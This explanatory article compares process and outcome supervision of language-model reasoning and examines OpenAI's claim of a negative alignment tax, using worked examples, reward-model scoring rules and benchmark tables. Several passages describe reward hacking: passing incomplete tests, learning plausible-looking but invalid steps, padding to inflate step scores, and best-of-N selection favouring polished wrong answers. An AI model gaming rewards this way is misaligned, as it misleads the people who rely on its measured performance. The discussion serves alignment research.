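# Does supervising reasoning steps cost capability, or improve it?

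## Rewarding the steps or rewarding the answer

Large language models do better on mathematics, logic and programming problems when they write out their reasoning before answering. Developers can train them with feedback on the final answer alone, called outcome supervision, or on each intermediate step, called process supervision. OpenAI reported in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that rewarding each correct step had beaten rewarding correct final answers on mathematics problems. It called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method it considered safer also produced the more capable model.

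### One problem, two flawed solutions

Take a word problem of the kind children meet at school. A courier makes 2 trips and carries 2 crates on each trip. Every crate holds 12 bottles. On the way 6 bottles break, and she sells the rest for £2 each. How much money does she take? The correct answer is £84. A model might write either of these:

| | The £88 solution | The £84 solution |
|---|---|---|
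| Line 1 | 2 trips × 2 crates = 4 crates | 2 trips + 2 crates = 4 crates **(wrong)** |
| Line 2 | 4 × 12 = 48 bottles | 4 × 12 = 48 bottles |
| Line 3 | 48 − 6 = 44 bottles **(wrong)** | 48 − 6 = 42 bottles |
| Line 4 | 44 × £2 = £88 | 42 × £2 = £84 |
| Line 5 | She takes £88 | She takes £84 |
| Outcome supervision | Wrong | Right |
| Process supervision | Lines 1 and 2 right, line 3 wrong | Line 1 wrong |

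Outcome supervision marks the £88 solution wrong without showing which step failed. A learner that treats the whole solution as bad also becomes a little less likely to multiply trips by crates, even though that step was correct. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) say that a main weakness of reinforcement learning on final results is that it gives no credit for correct steps in a partly successful solution. Process supervision credits the first two lines and marks the subtraction in line 3 as the error.

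The arithmetic in line 4 of the £88 solution is correct (44 × 2 = 88), but the line is useless as part of the solution, which makes it awkward to label. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, the DeepMind study that first compared the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake and labelled every line from there on as incorrect. Each label therefore records whether the solution is correct up to that line. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stopped labelling at the first wrong step to keep the comparison between process and outcome supervision clean. A learner whose solution is marked wrong already knows that it contains a mistake, so process supervision then adds only the mistake's location.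 The rule also keeps the labelling work similar, because a person judging a solution without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway.

The £84 solution is the more troublesome of the two. The model adds trips to crates, which makes no sense but gives the right number because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal. With 3 crates on each trip, the same method would give 5 crates instead of 6. Outcome supervision rewards the method anyway. Researchers call such a solution a false positive, and real models produce them. Uesato and colleagues print an example, which they say they chose because it was bad, in which a model counts face masks and reaches the correct total of 12 using the claim that there are "2 days in a day".

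Uesato and colleagues thought false positives were unlikely in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues, who used harder competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark, thought that this benchmark arguably over-emphasised false positives. They therefore also ran a comparison in which a stronger model supplied the outcome labels instead of the answer key, which they considered the fairer baseline.

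### Reward models and their two uses

People cannot grade every solution a model writes, so developers train a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on the final result. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict at every token (a word or word fragment) whether the whole solution was correct, and they used the prediction at the last token as the score. A program produced most of the labels by comparing final answers, so the ORM needed no human graders.

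A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In the OpenAI work, the PRM estimated the probability that each line was correct, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. One very low probability therefore gives the solution a low score, however high the others are. If a PRM gives the five lines of the £88 solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60, the product is about 0.03. A sound solution with 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 gets about 0.84.

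A reward model trained on final answers may end up checking the reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They guess that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given, but warned that this may hold only for tasks like grade-school arithmetic.

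Developers can use a reward model to choose among finished solutions or to train the policy, which is the model that writes them. Success at choosing does not guarantee success at training. In best-of-N selection, also known as reranking, the policy writes N solutions and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This does not change the policy. In reinforcement learning, training makes the policy more likely to write solutions that score well and less likely to write ones that score badly, and the resulting policy can then work without the reward model. Lightman and colleagues used only selection and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later.

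Single-sample accuracy is the share of problems the policy gets right with one attempt at each. Best-of-N accuracy is the share it gets right when a scorer picks one of N attempts, so it measures the policy and the scorer together. Majority voting uses no reward model. The policy writes many solutions to each problem, and the system takes the most common final answer.

Suppose a policy correctly reaches £84 on 30% of its attempts at the courier problem. A vote among ten attempts will usually return £84 if the wrong answers are scattered, but if half of all attempts contain the same slip and end at £88, it will usually return £88. A perfect scorer choosing among ten attempts fails only when all ten are wrong, which has a probability of 0.7^10, or about 3%. Real scorers make mistakes, and one that gives high scores to a particular error can do worse than no scorer.

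These measures can differ widely for the same policy. Uesato and colleagues prompted a 70-billion-parameter model with five worked examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It solved 22.3% of the problems with one attempt each, 58.5% with majority voting over 96 attempts, and 72.2% when the votes were weighted by an ORM's scores. Any comparison between ORMs and PRMs therefore has to keep N the same, and ought to include majority voting as a baseline, because voting alone produces much of the gain.

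### Rewards from a rule

Reinforcement learning on final answers does not need a reward model if a program can check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A rule compared the final answer with the known one, or ran a program against a set of tests, and a further reward covered formatting. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so (leaving formatting aside) each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers,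 single-sample accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, and voting among samples raised it to 86.7%. This kind of reward is called a verifiable outcome reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, notes that the literature also calls it a "rule-based reward" and abbreviates the training method to RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method needs a result that can be checked. A proof has no final number, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) used a trained language model to verify proofs.

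### Finding the step that went wrong

Anyone who trains a model on final results has to work out which part of a long solution earned or lost the reward. This credit assignment problem is the main reason researchers expected step-level feedback to produce better models. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) define the difference formally in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. Outcome supervision gives zero reward at every token except the last, while process supervision gives a reward at the end of each step. Process supervision therefore provides a denser signal, but it needs expensive labels.

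A reward for the final answer alone can be very sparse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, estimates that a solution to a grade-school problem takes roughly 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME. The group comparison that DeepSeek used gives every token in a solution the same weight, whether the update makes the solution more or less likely.

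Lightman and colleagues argued that judging only the final answer is most limiting on hard problems, and simple arithmetic supports them. If a policy fails on 95 of 100 attempts, the verdict "wrong" is expected and carries about 0.07 bits of information. Identifying the first faulty line in a twenty-line solution, when every line is equally suspect beforehand, carries about 4.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues believed this difference explained their PRM's advantage, but they did not test that explanation separately.

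Averaging over samples partly answers this objection and helps explain how training on answers can work at all. The 16 pushes in a group add up to zero, so if all 16 solutions to the courier problem open with the same line, 2 × 2 = 4 crates, the pushes on that line roughly cancel. The line with 44 bottles occurs only in solutions that fail, so its pushes all point down. Averaging thus provides much of the benefit of step labels without anyone having to find the mistake. Zhang judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for single written solutions of some thousands of tokens, but breaks down for agents that take dozens of actions with tools. Averaging also does nothing about the £84 solution, which added trips to crates and still earned the reward. Only other problems, with other numbers, can correct that habit.

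Several methods use extra compute to get step-level feedback from final answers. Zhang describes one, Math-Shepherd (2024), that samples many continuations from each point in a solution and counts how many reach the right answer. In the £88 solution, a decent policy will often reach £84 from line 2 but almost never from line 3, and this drop identifies the subtraction as the error. Xi and colleagues instead start the policy partway through a correct solution, near the end at first and then further back, so that a failure can only come from the lines it has just written. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM on final-answer labels alone, treating a chain of reasoning as only as strong as its weakest step. A PRM therefore doesn't need human step labels, and if PRMs outperform ORMs, that doesn't necessarily show that human supervision of reasoning helps. Sampling continuations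 can also miss a faulty step that leads to the right answer, just as checking only the final answer can. Most continuations from "2 + 2 = 4 crates" will reach £84, so the method will label that line correct.

Finer feedback also gives the policy more to exploit. Reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better, can occur under both kinds of supervision. With outcome rewards, a program can pass an incomplete set of tests without solving the problem. With step rewards, Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, a PRM that favours plausible-looking steps over valid ones can teach the policy to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. Simply adding up step scores also invites padding. If every acceptable line earns a point, stating ten times that a crate holds 12 bottles earns ten points. Zhang reports that a 2025 method called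 PURE counters this by valuing a solution at its worst remaining step instead of the sum, so padding gains nothing. DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, whether outcome-based or process-based, because it had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training and because retraining them took a great deal of compute.

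## What a negative alignment tax means and what the claim requires

DeepSeek-AI chose not to use step rewards, though it would have had good reason to use them if they made models both safer and more capable at no extra cost. Whether that choice counts against OpenAI's "negative alignment tax" depends on what OpenAI meant by the phrase, and researchers have used "alignment tax" for several different quantities.

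### Where the term comes from

An alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system, one that does what people intend, instead of an unaligned system for the same job. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on a forum that hosts much of the writing about AI safety, counts developers' time, extra compute and lost performance as part of this cost. A blog post, *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, and its popularity to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a similar reference entry, lists a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment adds, and a talk by Christiano that it dates to 2020. According to LessWrong, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can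 reduce it until developers are willing to accept it. OpenAI's claim that process supervision has a negative alignment tax belongs to the second approach.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, used benchmarks to measure the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The worry, as they described it, was that aligned models might be weaker than "raw or unaligned models". Their alignment method was only a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, so they could run each test with and without it. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made small models clearly worse but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction benchmark, it slightly lowered accuracy at every size. They warned that stronger alignment methods might still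 carry a large alignment tax.

OpenAI encountered the tax when it trained GPT-3 on human preferences to produce InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang et al. (2022) reported that scores fell on public benchmarks of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French, and called this an alignment tax. Mixing in some training on GPT-3's original text data recovered much of the loss and lifted the model above GPT-3 on one benchmark, though it still trailed on two reading-comprehension sets and on translation.

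A month later Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that training on human feedback caused "severe 'alignment taxes'" in small models but produced gains they called alignment bonuses in models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The bonus appeared when the prompt contained no worked examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the large models scored the same as they had before the training. This suggests that the large models already had much of the ability but needed examples to show it, and that the training made the ability easier to draw out. Bai and colleagues presumed that better instruction-following explained a similar gain in programming. They also noted that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

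The idea of a tax below zero predates the 2023 OpenAI paper on process supervision. Jan Leike, who co-wrote that paper, had already used the phrase "negative performance tax" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that LessWrong users were linking to by January 2023. The post separates performance taxes from development taxes (researchers' time, compute, pay for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay before release). AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division into performance, cost and date.

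The split matters because the taxes can have opposite signs. OpenAI's customers mostly preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, so the tax on usefulness to them was negative. The development tax was still positive. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final training runs of the largest InstructGPT model used about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike roughly guessed that the total, including staff, labelling and infrastructure, was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost.

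All of these comparisons set an aligned model against the raw model it came from, and many researchers still use the term "alignment tax" this way. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) measures the tax as lost performance on other language tasks, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to stop reinforcement learning when the loss on a general knowledge benchmark passes a threshold, typically 2–5%. The 2023 claim has a different baseline, because Lightman and colleagues compared two ways of supervising a reward model and did not include the raw model. A process-supervised system could therefore beat an outcome-supervised one on mathematics while both did worse than the raw model on, for instance, translation.

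### What OpenAI claimed

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that process supervision incurs "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". Lightman and colleagues leave out the qualifier about math in the same sentence of their paper, but they add almost at once that nobody knows how far the results extend beyond mathematics. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that process supervision may offer "the best of both worlds" if the results generalise.

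The argument about adoption came from the InstructGPT work, in which Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption" because a tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but less aligned. Leike argued that if several companies start with equally good pretrained models and one accepts a performance loss for the sake of alignment, customers who care about the lost capability will go elsewhere. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he conceded that the products differed in other ways. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to process supervision, arguing that pressure to deploy the most capable model normally works against safer methods but would favour this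 one.

This argument doesn't strictly need a negative tax. According to LessWrong, a developer already has no reason to deploy the unaligned version when the tax is zero. With a negative tax, even a company with no interest in safety would choose process supervision for its own benefit. The size of the tax also matters, because a slight gain in accuracy may not persuade anyone to hire labellers.

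OpenAI's announcement describes more than its experiment tested. It describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and gives as the main safety benefit that this trains the model to write reasoning people endorse. The experiment used step supervision only to select among solutions the policy had already written. The policy's only supervision on the MATH problems was fine-tuning on solutions with correct final answers, which the researchers used to teach it a line-by-line format. Lightman and colleagues therefore measured a gain from selection, but did not train a policy on step rewards, which the promised safety benefit depends on.

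Some writers have since drawn much larger conclusions from negative alignment taxes. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, argues that the significant tax alignment researchers had long predicted looks increasingly unlikely. *Here are some different things you might have clustered as “alignment tax”* gives a good reason for caution. Alignment work may, on average, make AI more useful, and a dangerous transformative system may still be easier to build than a safe one, so evidence for the first claim doesn't show whether the second is true. OpenAI's result is narrower than either claim because it concerns one technique on one kind of problem.

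### The tax as a difference between two systems

A definition makes the claim testable. Let O(B) be the capability of the best outcome-supervised system that a developer can build and run on a budget B, and let P(B) be the capability of a process-supervised system on the same budget. The alignment tax of process supervision is

T(B) = O(B) − P(B).

If capability is the percentage of test problems solved, T(B) = 3 means choosing process supervision lowers capability by three percentage points, and T(B) = −5 means choosing it raises capability by five. The budget covers everything the developer pays for, including labels, training compute and the compute used on each problem when the system runs.

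Seemingly minor choices can change the sign of T(B). The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Two teams start from the same pretrained model. The process team trains a PRM and uses it both to train its policy and to choose among solutions. The outcome team has several options.

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Outcome team | Process team | T(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem; outcome policy trained on ORM scores | 56% | 52% | +4 |
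| 64 attempts by those policies; the ORM or PRM picks one | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| 64 attempts; the outcome team takes a majority vote | 77% | 79% | −2 |
| 64 attempts; the outcome team trains on program-checked answers, then votes | 82% | 79% | +3 |
| 64 attempts; ORM or PRM picks; equal spending on labels instead of equal numbers of labelled solutions | 74% | 71% | +3 |

With one attempt each, the outcome team is ahead because its policy is better. With 64 attempts, the process team leads by five points because its scorer more than makes up for its weaker policy. Replacing the ORM with a majority vote cuts that lead to two points, and a policy trained on program-checked answers puts the outcome team ahead. In the last row, the teams spend the same amount on labels. Step labels cost more, so the process team can afford fewer labelled solutions and its PRM gets worse.

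The fair figure for 64 attempts with equal numbers of labelled solutions is +3, because O(B) is the best outcome-supervised system. The −5 is correct, but it comes from a comparison with a weaker system. Real comparisons also shift when the baseline is stronger. On the AP Calculus questions in OpenAI's own test, the PRM beat the ORM by 17.8 points but majority voting by only 6.7. Lightman and colleagues had a preference about which kind of outcome label made the fairer baseline, but invited readers to decide for themselves.

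Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in compute instead of accuracy. The tax is the extra compute an aligned model needs, when answering, to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. For the invented teams, if the PRM needed only 16 attempts to reach the 74% that the ORM reached with 64, and scoring took no compute, the tax would be −75%. This measure converts directly into money, but it leaves out the cost of labels, which Leike counts as a development tax, and it is undefined when extra attempts never close the gap.

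### Six premises

Taken at full strength, OpenAI's claim and its argument about adoption rest on six premises. Each can fail separately.

1. Scorers trained on step labels select better solutions than scorers trained on final results. An ORM or a simple majority vote that did as well with the same policy and the same number of attempts would refute this.
2. The gain reaches the trained policy. This would fail if a policy trained on step rewards solved no more problems in one attempt than its twin trained on outcome rewards.
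3. The gain survives equal cost. To refute it, give the outcome team the money that step labels would have cost, let it buy more problems, more samples or a larger model, and show that it catches up. The answer may depend on scale. Leike observed that most of the cost of alignment work doesn't grow with the size of the model, so a fixed bill for labels weighs less on a larger project.
4. The gain persists as models get stronger. A series of increasingly capable policies, with the method held constant, in which the advantage shrank to nothing would count against it. The history of the term is a warning here, since Bai and colleagues saw a severe tax turn into a bonus as their models grew, and a sign that flips once with scale could flip again.
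5. The gain holds outside mathematics. Controlled comparisons in programming, law, science or work with tools would refute this if the outcome-supervised system matched or beat the other. A failure in one field would limit the claim without overturning the result for mathematics.
6. The system that is more capable is also more legible. Evidence against this would be readers who found mistakes no more easily in its reasoning, or a trace error (the share of correctly answered problems with a wrong step in the reasoning) no lower than that of its rival.

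The last premise makes the tax an *alignment* tax. Without it, process supervision might still be a better way to train models, but it would have no safety benefit. The 2023 experiment addressed this premise least. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision was more likely to produce interpretable reasoning because it encourages a process that people endorse, but they scored their systems on final answers. The two benefits also have to occur in the same system. If a readable policy solved fewer problems than a less readable one, that would be an ordinary positive tax.

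The other failures are less serious. If process supervision improved selection among attempts but not the policy itself, a developer willing to run many attempts at each problem could still have a negative tax. If the gain vanished at equal cost, process supervision might still appeal to someone who already had the labels. But neither case would give companies in general the commercial reason to adopt it that OpenAI hoped for.

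### When outcome training is enough

A developer can show that outcome training suffices by training one model on final answers and reaching a high score. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way and scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, which gives a value for O(B). Calculating T(B) also requires P(B), the score the model would have reached with step rewards and the same compute, which might have been 70% or 85%.

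Showing that process training is worse requires running both methods from the same starting policy, on the same budget and with comparable tuning effort, and finding T(B) above zero. Published successes of outcome training can't replace that experiment, though they raise the score that a process-supervised system has to beat. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models because of reward hacking, but this is only indirect evidence about process supervision, since a checker that verified each step by rule would prevent most of that hacking.

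Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final-answer error on grade-school math problems, so outcome training was sufficient there and process training was no worse. To reconcile this with their own result, Lightman and colleagues suggested that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better once there is a lot of it. If they are right, the tax T(B) was near zero at the DeepMind budget and negative at a larger one.

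If training on final answers is sufficient, the argument that developers will adopt step supervision is weaker, even where this doesn't settle the sign of T(B). A developer whose models keep improving on free, automatically checked answers has little reason to find out whether paid step labels would have done slightly better.

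## Choosing among sampled answers with a step-level scorer

OpenAI's evidence for a negative alignment tax comes from an experiment in choosing among sampled answers. Lightman and colleagues had one fixed policy write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, then compared a PRM, an ORM and a majority vote as ways to choose one answer. A program checked each chosen answer against the key. The researchers did not train the policy on the scores, so any difference between the PRM and the ORM came from the scorers.

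### How the scorer learns and scores

Labellers read the policy's solutions to MATH problems line by line and marked each line positive, negative or neutral. Positive lines were correct and reasonable, negative lines were incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral lines were ambiguous, such as a subtly misleading remark or a poor but technically valid suggestion. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding whether to count ambiguous lines as good or bad. Labelling stopped at the first negative line.

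The researchers then took a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback and fine-tuned it to predict the label after each line. The prediction is a single token, so this is ordinary language-model training, and one pass over a finished solution gives a probability for every line.

To choose among solutions, the researchers need one score for each. They could multiply the line probabilities or take the lowest, and either way, they could count neutral lines as correct or as wrong. The two solutions below, with invented probabilities, show how these choices can matter. The problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 4 or of 6, and the answer is 33.

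| | The 33 solution (right) | The 37 solution (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | There are 25 multiples of 4: 0.98 | There are 25 multiples of 4: 0.98 |
| Line 2 | There are 16 multiples of 6: 0.97 | There are 16 multiples of 6: 0.97 |
| Line 3 | We could also write out both lists: 0.25 positive, 0.70 neutral | Multiples of both are multiples of 24, and there are 4: 0.30 |
| Line 4 | Multiples of both are multiples of 12, and there are 8: 0.94 | 25 + 16 − 4 = 37: 0.45 |
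| Line 5 | 25 + 16 − 8 = 33: 0.97 | |
| Product, neutral counts as correct | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Minimum, neutral counts as correct | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Product, neutral counts as wrong | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Minimum, neutral counts as wrong | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Three of the four rules pick the right solution. The last one picks the wrong solution because it scores an idle remark lower than a real mistake. In practice, Lightman and colleagues found only minor differences among the four rules. They settled on the product with neutral lines counted as correct, though they noted that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Thirty lines at 0.97 each multiply to 0.40, while ten such lines multiply to 0.74.

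The low score on line 3 keeps the 37 solution's overall score low under both the product and the minimum, whatever score the PRM gives line 4. This is useful because the labels stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM had no training on lines after a mistake.

### Up to 1,860 attempts at each problem

The test used 500 MATH problems held out from training. When choosing among all 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4% and majority voting for 69.6%.

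The PRM's lead over the ORM is therefore 29 problems, or 5.8 points. If the two scorers had been tested on separate sets of 500 problems, the lead would be a little over twice its standard error of about 2.7 points. They were tested on the same problems and solutions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. The ORM's lead over voting, 14 problems, is much less certain, and Lightman and colleagues describe the ORM as only slightly better than the vote. They also tried weighting the votes by the reward models' scores, which had helped in the 2022 DeepMind study, but saw no noticeable improvement.

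The PRM was ahead at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. *Whether or Where?* (2026), an analysis of reward hacking in best-of-N selection, contains a formula that helps to explain why. Take all the solutions a policy might write to one problem and rank them by score, so that each has a rank u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). Let Q(u) be the share of solutions at rank u that are correct. A solution at rank u outscores one random rival with probability u, and N − 1 rivals with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N solutions could be the winner, so the chance that the winner is correct is

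V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. The winner's average rank is N/(N+1), which is 0.91 for 10 samples and 0.9995 for 1,860. Suppose a scorer ranks solutions well in general but gives its top 0.1% of scores to one polished wrong argument. It would pick that argument only 1% of the time with 10 samples, but 84% of the time with 1,860.

The widening gap suggests that the PRM was more reliable than the ORM among the solutions each rated highest. Results by problem difficulty also support this. Lightman and colleagues split the test problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them. In the easiest group, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as N grew, because a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that it rated highest. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same samples.

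The main weakness of this test is that the two scorers learned from different data. The PRM learned from PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels. To get more from each label, Lightman and colleagues had mostly shown labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The ORM learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger with no overlap. The researchers said that the two sets were not directly comparable and that each was their best attempt with that kind of supervision. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have been a poor test because that set contains so many wrong answers. They tried adding randomly drawn solutions to PRM800K and training the ORM on the mixture, but this didn't improve the ORM.

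This difference may have favoured either scorer, because the ORM had more examples but the PRM had more instructive ones. The PRM's data also depended on the answer key, which the researchers used to find the convincing wrong solutions. The large PRM therefore relied on some outcome information as well as step labels, so the 5.8 points can't all be credited to step labels.

### The same solutions with three kinds of label

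To separate these effects, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which the label was the only thing that varied. Human labels for it would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the labellers. The small models had about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. A small policy wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and each solution received three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first line it judged wrong;
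- a single verdict from the large PRM, which called a solution correct only if every line passed;
- a single verdict from checking the final answer.

A line counted as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. The researchers called this threshold arbitrary and set it low because the large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels.

The £84 solution to the courier problem added trips to crates and still reached the right total. The step labels would mark line 1 as wrong, the large PRM would judge the whole solution wrong without locating the error, and the answer check would pass it.

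Lightman and colleagues trained a small PRM on the step labels and two small ORMs, one on the large PRM's verdicts and one on answer checks. They compared the three with best-of-500 selection, over three training runs each. The PRM did clearly best at every amount of training data, and the ORM trained on the large PRM's verdicts came second, noticeably ahead of the other ORM. False positives, which the answer check rewards and the large PRM can catch, can largely explain the gap between the two ORMs. The PRM and the better ORM learned from the same judge, so the obvious explanation for the gap between them is that step labels also show where the mistake is.

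One objection to this design is that the judge itself learned from human step labels. This helps the ORM, because a verdict that passes a solution only if every line is sound contains information that an answer key doesn't, and the PRM still beat the ORM. The PRM's own labels are a more serious worry. A machine judge makes systematic mistakes, and a smaller model of similar design may learn its labels more easily than human labels, which vary with mood and skill, so the margin might have been smaller with human labels. But the final test used the answer key, so the small PRM would have gained nothing by copying the large one's mistakes.

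The test also has a limitation that probably worked against the PRM. It counted a chosen solution as a success whenever its final answer was correct, however bad the reasoning. A PRM that rejected the £84 solution in favour of a sound one got no credit, and it lost a point if the solution it preferred had a wrong final answer.

### Exams newer than the training data

Some MATH problems had probably got into the models' pretraining text, since they appear in many places online. Lightman and colleagues had removed MATH problems from their additional mathematics training data by matching strings, but they couldn't rule out rephrased copies. They expected any contamination to help all the methods about equally. They also pointed out that the PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the policy solved on only a few per cent of its attempts, a success rate that would be unlikely if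 the policy had memorised them.

The second reply is stronger than the first. Every method chose from the same solutions, so they would all share any contamination of the policy. But the scorers are also fine-tuned GPT-4 models, and a PRM and an ORM might not benefit equally from having seen a solution before. The researchers therefore also tested both on exams published after they had compiled the pretraining data: Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit, and the AMC 10 and 12, two school mathematics competitions. The policy wrote 100 solutions per question.

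| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives 224 questions, but the counts in its table add up to 234. The total of 234 is probably right, because weighting the four exam scores by the table's counts reproduces the overall figures for the PRM and for voting.

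The PRM came first on all four exams, which is good evidence that its lead on MATH didn't come from memorised problems. The ORM did worse than its overall score suggests, losing to a simple majority vote on all three AP exams and beating it only on the AMC questions, where voting did badly. The PRM beat the vote by 4.5 to 8.3 points on the AP exams and by 20.4 points on the AMC. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, which is more likely on hard competition questions, but a good scorer can still find a rare correct solution.

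Later step scorers have not always transferred so well. *PROCESSBENCH*, which tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution, found that existing PRMs typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models did better when prompted to criticise each step. So did a new PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K, which suggests that OpenAI's human labels were unusually good training data.

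### Later comparisons at equal sampling budgets

Researchers have since repeated the comparison with openly available models, often on the same 500 problems, which became a standard benchmark called MATH500. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of scorer on the same data with the same code, which avoids the mismatch in OpenAI's large-scale test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, generated the solutions. The table gives the results for scorers built on a 3-billion-parameter model, on MATH500 and on GSM-Plus, which tests how robustly models solve mathematics problems. A perfect scorer succeeds whenever at least one of the N solutions is correct.

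| Scorer | MATH500, N = 8 | MATH500, N = 128 | GSM-Plus, N = 8 | GSM-Plus, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2% | 44.8% | 66.3% | 64.2% |
| ORM | 51.6% | 49.2% | 66.8% | 65.7% |
| PRM | 54.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| Conditional reward model | 53.0% | 56.6% | 67.8% | 68.7% |
| Perfect scorer | 73.8% | 90.2% | 79.2% | 85.5% |

The team ran this test with two sizes of scorer, two benchmarks and five values of N, and the PRM beat the ORM in all 20 comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. On MATH500 the ORM got worse as N rose from 8 to 128 while the PRM stayed level, a pattern that OpenAI's test showed only on its easiest group of problems. With 128 solutions, 90.2% of the MATH500 problems had at least one correct solution, but the best scorer picked a correct one for only 56.6%.

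The step labels came from Math-Shepherd's automatic method rather than people, so the result supports scoring by steps but provides little evidence about human supervision of steps.

Using the same N for each method also doesn't equalize compute when one of the methods is voting, which needs no scorer. *TrajSelector* (2025), which proposes a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters, points out that the usual step scorers have about 7 billion and are nearly as large as the model whose solutions they judge.

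Conditional reward modelling, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, changes how the step scores relate to the final answer. Let h(t) be the probability that line t is the first to go wrong, given that everything before it was right. The probability that a solution of T lines is right from start to finish is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

This is the same arithmetic as OpenAI's product, but the training differs. OpenAI's PRM learned to label each line separately, and nothing in its training tied the product to whether the final answer was correct. The conditional model learns to make S(T) high for solutions with correct answers and low for the others. For solutions with wrong answers, it also learns to put the first error at the labelled line. A score of 0.8 should then mean about the same on one problem as on another.

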